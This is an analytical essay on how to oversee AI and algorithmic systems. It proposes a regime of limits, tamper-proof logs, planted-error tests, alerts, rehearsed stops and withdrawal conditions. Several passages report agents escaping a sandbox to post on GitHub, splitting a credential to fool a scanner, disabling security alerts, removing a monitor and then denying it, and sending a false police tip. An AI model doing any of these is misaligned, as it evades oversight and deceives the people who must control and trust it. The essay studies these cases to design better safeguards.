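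After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the US in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. A search of health records through the pilot version of Sentinel found that bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors probably saw less reason to report bleeding from warfarin because they had known for decades that it was a side effect. A later FDA study of Medicare patients, which took more account of differences between the two groups, found more bleeding in the stomach and bowel with dabigatran but less in the brain. Searching records supplies the totals that reports lack, but the results can still mislead if the comparison doesn't account for differences between groups.

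Oversight of AI medical devices still depends mostly on incident reports. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 of these (25%) might involve a problem with the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

AI errors can also be hard to spot. Staff notice when a scanner breaks, but when its software misses a tumour, the result looks like any other clear scan. If someone finds the cancer a year later, they may not know that AI read the first image. A search of health records could find such cases, but only if the records show which patients' scans were read by AI and by which version of the software.

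### Why AI incident databases undercount

Public databases have the same problems on a larger scale. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and relies largely on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that collects news reports automatically.

An incident therefore usually has to become news before anyone can count it. Suppose that AI systems wrongly refuse 1,000 people a loan. If half suspect a mistake, a fifth of those learn that AI was involved, and a tenth of those persuade a journalist to write about it, the database gains 10 cases. If journalists then become twice as likely to cover such cases, the number will rise to 20 without any more wrong refusals.

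Some victims can't report an incident because they don't know it happened, as was the case for Services Australia before OpenAI's email. Companies may also settle complaints in private. The databases can also overcount, for example when editors include a case in which AI played little part. The databases are therefore most useful for showing what kinds of failure occur.

### What a usable report contains

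A report is most useful if someone at another organisation could use it to look for the same fault. The cases in earlier sections suggest what it should include:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The system's version, instructions, tools and permissions | A false police tip means one thing if the instructions forbade sending forms and another if they did not |
| Times of the first failure, first alert, first human review, effective stop and disclosure | A single "response time" can hide hours in which the system kept running |
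| Which monitors were on, and what they flagged | A monitor that was off needs a different fix from one that missed the failure |
| Who was harmed or exposed, and when they were told | Affected organisations may need to close a weakness immediately |
| How the failure came to light, and how many other cases the company searched | Three incidents in 100 runs are more worrying than three in 100,000 |
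| What the company changed, and how it tested the change | Others can judge whether the fix would work for them |
| What remains unknown | An early report can warn people without claiming to be complete |

Some details of an incident should not be made public, because a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker and transcripts may contain private data. A company can send the technical details to the affected organisation and a regulator first, then publish a shorter version once the weakness is fixed. The first message may need to contain only what happened, who is at risk and whom to call.

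### Warnings that arrive too late for a person

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, missed warnings of a software error before the market opened on 1 August 2012. It began using new trading software that day, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, an internal system began emailing staff about the error at about 8:01 a.m. and sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

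Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them. The firm lost over $460 million.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a team that took 30 minutes to decide whether an alert was real would have lost $300 million. The 89 minutes before the market opened were the only time a person could have prevented the loss by reading a message.

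The commission's market access rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders exceed preset financial limits or appear mistaken. The commission found that Knight's controls were inadequate and fined it $12 million. The firm had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop new orders.

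AI agents similarly need limits that block further actions when exceeded. A deployer can easily cap spending because every order has a price, and could also cap how many files an agent deletes or how many messages it sends in an hour. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a single message, so such caps would not have blocked it.

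## What a well-designed oversight regime would contain

People who agree that oversight often fails still disagree about how to fix it. The six main proposals differ on who should act and when, and a good regime would include elements of all of them.

### Six proposals

One proposal is to equip overseers better, since many who failed never had a fair chance of succeeding. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. An overseer may only have to take over when the system reaches its limits, may also have to catch its errors, or may have to work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. An employer that knows which of these it wants can work out how much time, training and information the job requires. Writing the roles down sometimes helps. When they tried their planning template on a hiring system, Gaube and colleagues noticed that two people shared the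 oversight and each might leave it to the other. They also accept that people are bad at long periods of passive watching, and that real-time oversight of many interacting agents may be infeasible.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that relying on human review lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. He wants agencies to justify each system in two stages before adopting it. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. It could then adopt the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval. Under such a rule, the Australian government, whose own lawyers had already objected to Robodebt's income averaging, would have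 had to defend the method in public before sending any debt notices.

Neither approach works well for an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour, which is the best argument for letting AI monitor AI. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands, while human testers approved most of them. The main worry is that the monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent.

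Some people want an outside authority with the power to stop a system, because the organisation running it often gains from keeping it going. The department responsible for Robodebt continued the scheme despite warnings. An outside authority with this power could have halted it without the department's agreement. But even a regulator that took only an hour to respond would have been too late to stop Knight Capital's unwanted trading, which lasted 45 minutes.

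President Trump, advised by executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, has urged the industry to police itself, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Self-policing can be fast and well informed. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes rules the company adopted within months of the Hugging Face attack. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. However, a company that writes its own rules can relax them when a competitor gets ahead.

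thezvi argues that monitoring can't keep a misaligned model safe for long. His example is an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told it to post some results only to Slack, a workplace chat app, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and posted them on GitHub, a public site for code. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces that the scanner would not recognise. OpenAI's new safeguards catch more of these attempts, but thezvi says they mostly leave the motive in place. An employer would dismiss someone who kept trying to get around its controls, and he thinks a developer should permanently lock out such a model.

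### Where the proposals conflict and combine

The proposals disagree most about how to interpret blocked attempts. If a monitor stops a model from escaping 50 times, the monitor's designers can count each block as a success, while thezvi would see each attempt as a reason to withdraw the model. Both have a point, because the monitor worked and the model is untrustworthy. A regime should therefore count blocked attempts against the model and set a limit in advance.

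Agents still need monitoring even when limits are placed on what they can do. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that constraints alone work only if someone can predict the failures. OpenAI needed both constraints and monitoring to discover its model's escapes.

Green's position is easier to reconcile with that of Gaube and colleagues. Green asks whether an agency should use a system at all, while Gaube and colleagues mostly ask how to oversee one that is in use. Green also demands evidence that the proposed oversight works, which tests of overseers can provide.

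Companies' *safety cases*, reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, resemble Green's first stage. Raj reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses agents. These may not yet be very rigorous, since The Indian Express quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's safety advisers and a board committee may review its decisions, but this review is internal, whereas Green wants public approval.

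Self-policing and outside authority are hard to combine because each gives the last word to a different party. One way to do it is to let the company stop a system, since only the company can act within minutes, and give an outside body a say in whether the system restarts, a decision that can usually wait a few days.

### Who is responsible for each part

The regime has ten parts, listed roughly in the order in which an organisation would set them up.

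| Part | Who is responsible | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Written limit of authority | Deployer, using what the developer knows about the system's weaknesses | Moderate: unclear limits contributed to several incidents, but no trial has tested the remedy |
| Logs the system can't alter | Developer builds them, deployer stores them | Moderate: investigators depend on logs, but nobody has measured how much harm they prevent |
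| Review scaled to harm | Deployer | Moderate: people refuse fewer dangerous commands after many requests, but the scaling itself is untested |
| Overseers tested with planted errors | Deployer's managers | Strong that people miss errors, weak that testing makes them more alert |
| Comparison group | Deployer, with analysts from outside the team running the system | Strong as a method, but rarely used for this purpose |
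| Alerts to a named person | Whoever runs the monitor | Moderate: based on incidents |
| Rehearsed stop | Developer builds it, deployer rehearses it | Moderate: based on incidents |
| Incident reports with deadlines | Developer and deployer, with a regulator to enforce them | Weak for AI, though aviation's experience is encouraging |
| Assessors not chosen by the assessed | Regulator or an independent fund | Strong for pollution audits, untested for AI |
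| Preset conditions for withdrawal | Senior managers, with an outside say on restarting | Weak: mostly reasoning from a few cases |

### Limits, logs and levels of review

A written limit of authority states what a system may do, which tools and data it may use, and what it must never do. It gives monitors something definite to check against, which they lacked when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, the cybersecurity specialist Chetan Arora warns that an agent can gradually gain access to more tools until it is doing far more than anyone approved. An organisation should therefore review the document whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

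The document should also state that some rules override task instructions. On 3 October, an OpenAI agent fixing a testing system had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. According to The Korea Times, it took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. A standing rule against changing safety controls would have made clear that the rule took priority over the chat instruction. Denying the agent permission to change those controls would have been safer.

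Ziosi and colleagues add that organisations need to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that most don't list the possibilities systematically. For a benefits score, one foreseeable misuse is treating a high score as proof of fraud. The limit could allow a high score to prompt a question to the claimant but never to stop a payment.

An oversight regime needs logs because what a system says about its own actions may be false. Three days after the alerts went off, another OpenAI agent removed a monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. Arora lists agents editing their own activity logs among the behaviours that current monitoring is likely to miss. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage, which prevents later changes, including accidental ones. The agent should have no login for the account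 that holds the logs.

Keeping complete logs can be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen say that it would be impractical for a bank to store every reasoning step and tool call of the agents that sign up its customers. They suggest sampling, as in network security, where engineers may record only one packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate is fine for measuring traffic, but it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of recording a particular deletion. A reasonable compromise is to log every action that changes something outside the system, such as a payment, a deletion or a message, and sample the rest. For decision systems, the log should also include what the reviewer saw and decided.

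Review should depend on how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could undo it:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Random sample afterwards | Automated check before the action |
| **Serious harm** | Automated check before, and a person soon afterwards | A person approves it first |

Scaling oversight to risk addresses the problem of people approving so many requests that they stop reading them. In Srikumar and Nguyen's view, engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently determine what companies monitor. Scaling can also save money. They report that Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first check flagged.

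An organisation can also move actions to a box in the table that requires less oversight by making them easier to undo. If the programmer in the first section had kept a backup, the agent's deletion would have been easy to reverse. But the tiers need to account for the combined effect of repeated actions, since sending one email is usually minor and sending 10,000 may not be.

### Overseers and a comparison group

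Overseers need enough time to disagree with the system. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green notes that they are often "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review. If a proper check takes six minutes, an overseer can complete 70 in a seven-hour day, so a manager who assigns 150 cases has in effect decided that most won't get one. Overseers also need the skill to judge a case themselves and the power to overrule the system without a superior's permission.

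Planted errors show whether these arrangements work, as they did in the trials with physicians. They can also help train overseers. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret warning signs, but in real cases that feedback often comes late or never. Overseers can find out the same day whether they caught a planted error. If many people miss the same error, managers should look at the workload, software and training before blaming anyone. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can otherwise become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

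A deployer needs a comparison group to find out whether people are better off with the system than without it, which planted errors don't show. The comparison can also reveal a feedback loop. A computer should choose at random which cases are handled without the system, because staff might choose easy ones. For agents, the deployer can give a random share of tasks to people working without an agent and count the defects that turn up later in both groups. Where it would be wrong to withhold a system, for instance because it clearly saves lives, a hospital group could introduce it at different sites in a random order and compare the early sites with the late ones.

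### Alerts and stops

Each alert should go to one named person who can stop the system without asking anyone, and to a deputy if that person doesn't respond within a few minutes. This addresses the failure before the Hugging Face attack, when nobody was responsible for putting the evidence together. Someone also has to be available to respond at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

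Taking turns on call from home costs less, but it is sustainable only if alerts are rare. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in cybersecurity operations centres experience burnout, and that many of the thousands of alerts they get each day are false. An organisation should therefore wake people only for possible serious harm, and pause the system automatically when a person might respond too late. OpenAI recommends doing both, by sending a priority alert to the person on call and automatically pausing the affected run.

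An organisation needs to rehearse stopping its AI systems because the stop may not work as expected, as OpenAI found in September. In a rehearsal, the organisation stops a real job without warning the people running it, times each step, and checks what keeps running. It should also look for jobs that the stop can't reach. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI continually checks whether any models are running outside Control Room, its central stop control.

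The safe way to stop also depends on the system. Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down, which makes sense for agents that might attack another company. A benefits system designed like that would stop paying people every time it failed. It should instead keep paying existing claimants while staff decide new cases by hand. A rehearsal would show whether enough staff still know how to do this.

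### Reports, assessors and withdrawal

Reporting deadlines have no effect on a company that never looks for incidents, so a regime should also require companies to search for them. When one company reports a new kind of failure, others with similar systems could be required to search their own records for it within a month. That deadline is realistic, since Anthropic's search after the Hugging Face disclosure took no more than nine days. A company that finds an incident should tell any affected organisation within a day, and could send the regulator a fuller report later.

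A regulator or independent fund should choose and pay the assessors and decide what they examine, because auditors who depend on the company they check have a reason to be lenient. The assessors would repeat a sample of the planted-error tests, compare the logs with what the company reported, and read the blocked attempts. Until there are enough qualified assessors to assign them at random, the regulator could at least have a second team recheck part of each assessment.

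A well-designed regime would set conditions for withdrawing a system. This is meant to address the failure in Robodebt, where officials had reasons to continue whatever they learned. The conditions are easier to agree on before jobs and reputations depend on the system. They could include a detection rate below a set minimum, worse results than the comparison group, or repeated attempts to get around controls.

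The regime should also set conditions in advance for resuming work after a pause. In August, OpenAI kept many research jobs paused until they met stricter security requirements. After the September escape, it resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. Both conditions are sensible, but OpenAI adopted them after the failures, while it was losing research time every day.

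### A benefits agency with 50,000 cases a month

Suppose a benefits agency uses a risk score to handle 50,000 cases a month (the figures here are invented). The software recommends cutting or stopping a payment in 5,000 of them, and a reviewer checks each recommendation before the agency acts on it.

Each month, a computer sets aside 1% of cases, or 500, for staff to decide without seeing the software's score. At 30 minutes each, these take 250 staff hours, about the work of one and a half people. The software still scores these cases but hides the results. It would have recommended cuts in 50 of them, and staff find that 10 of those cuts would have been wrong. If the same 20% error rate applies to all 5,000 recommended cuts, 1,000 are wrong each month. Staff make mistakes too, so a second caseworker should recheck some of their decisions.

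The agency also plants 200 wrong recommendations among the real ones. Reviewers catch 120, a detection rate of 60%. The margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about 7 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

The true detection rate is therefore probably between 53% and 67%. If reviewers do equally well with real errors, they catch 600 of the 1,000 wrong recommendations, and 400 people a month wrongly lose money. The estimate of 400 is much less certain than the detection rate because it depends on 10 wrong cuts out of 50. The true share of wrong recommendations could be from 11% to 33%, which would mean roughly 220 to 660 people wrongly losing money each month. After six months, the agency would have about 300 such cases, and if 20% were still wrong, the range would narrow to between 16% and 25%.

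The agency should compare the 60% catch rate with the minimum it set before the test. If that minimum was 70%, even the top of the range is below it, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the agency should stop the software from recommending cuts. If reviewers had caught 132 errors (66%), the range would have been 59% to 73%. Because that range includes 70%, the agency would have had to plant more errors to find out whether reviewers met the minimum.

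The agency could withdraw the recommendations but still use the score to choose whom to ask for payslips, and keep paying those claimants until a caseworker has looked at their reply. A claimant with a wrong score would then have some extra paperwork but wouldn't lose their rent money. Withdrawing the score completely would mean deciding all 5,000 cases by hand, which would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 16 staff. That would be much harder for an agency that had already let those people go.

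It should also check which errors the reviewers missed. Perhaps 100 of the planted errors were visible in the file, such as income the software had counted twice, and reviewers could find the other 100 only by phoning an employer. If they caught 90 of the visible errors and 30 of the others, telling them to pay more attention would achieve little. They would need time to make calls, and the agency could require a call before any cut.

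After making this change, the agency should plant another 200 errors. If the true detection rate had risen to 75%, the new test would have about a 90% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement, but it would usually miss a rise to 65%. The agency should bring back the recommendations only if the new result meets the minimum and the comparison group shows that claimants do no worse with the score than without it.

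### Cost, privacy and delay

The tests in this example take fairly little time. If each planted error takes half an hour to prepare and review, the agency spends 100 hours on them and 250 on the comparison group, or 1.4% of the 25,000 hours it would need to decide every case by hand. Frontier developers face much larger costs. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security requirements took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research. But finding failures late also takes a lot of work, as OpenAI's search through its old records shows.

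Complete logs can hold a lot of private information. Srikumar and Nguyen want privacy protections built into the log format from the start, covering what the log records, who can read it and how long the records are kept. A log could record that a caseworker opened a payslip without keeping a copy of it. The agency should also bar managers from using the logs for routine checks on staff, who might otherwise avoid overriding the score. Privacy and oversight will still conflict to some extent, because deleting records early protects claimants' privacy but can also destroy evidence they need for an appeal.

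Most of the regime causes little delay because it runs alongside ordinary work. The exceptions are justifying a system before adoption, approving actions that are hard to undo, and pausing after a failure. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow model releases. Waiting can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the benefits agency keeps paying claimants while it checks, some will have to repay more later, so it should set itself a deadline for deciding.

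### False reassurance and gaming

The objection that oversight gives false reassurance is harder to answer. Green's complaint about human review could apply to this whole regime, since an agency might set up all ten parts and use them to defend a bad system. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that having overseers can by itself create an illusion of control. Publishing results instead of procedures helps. Claimants learn much more from hearing, for example, that reviewers caught 60% of planted errors and what the agency did about it than from hearing that a person reviews every decision.

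Even a good test result can mislead, because the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Robodebt's reviewers could have caught 95% of planted arithmetic mistakes while the whole method remained unlawful. Green's public justification is better suited to finding that kind of fault, which is a reason to require it as well as the tests.

People can also game the measures. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation will catch every planted error, so the agency must count how often reviewers reject sound recommendations. Managers could improve the detection rate by planting obvious errors, so someone outside their unit should write the errors, base them on cases from successful appeals, and vary them from one test to the next.

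AI systems may also behave differently in tests. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI advises tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further progress. This works only if developers can tell when a model has recognised a test, which may become harder if models reveal less of their reasoning.

### What small deployers can drop

A five-person firm can't have someone on call all night, but it can switch its agent off when everyone goes home. If the work is low-risk, it can also do without its own AI monitor, assessor and comparison group, and rely on the vendor's logs and on outside assessments of the vendor. It should still have a one-page statement of the limits on the agent's authority, permissions that match those limits, backups, and a named person who has practised cutting off the agent's access.

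It can also plant far fewer errors, such as five. That is too few to estimate a detection rate, but it could show that nobody is really checking, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss all five only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01).

How much oversight a firm can safely drop depends more on what the AI does than on how many staff the firm has. Srikumar and Nguyen contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. Even a tiny lender using the second kind could wrongly refuse hundreds of people, and any legal duties still apply. It could share the burden of oversight with similar firms. If 20 small lenders used the same software in much the same way and each set aside 25 cases a month, they would have a shared monthly comparison group of 500. A lender that can't arrange this should use the software to sort documents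 and leave loan decisions to its staff.
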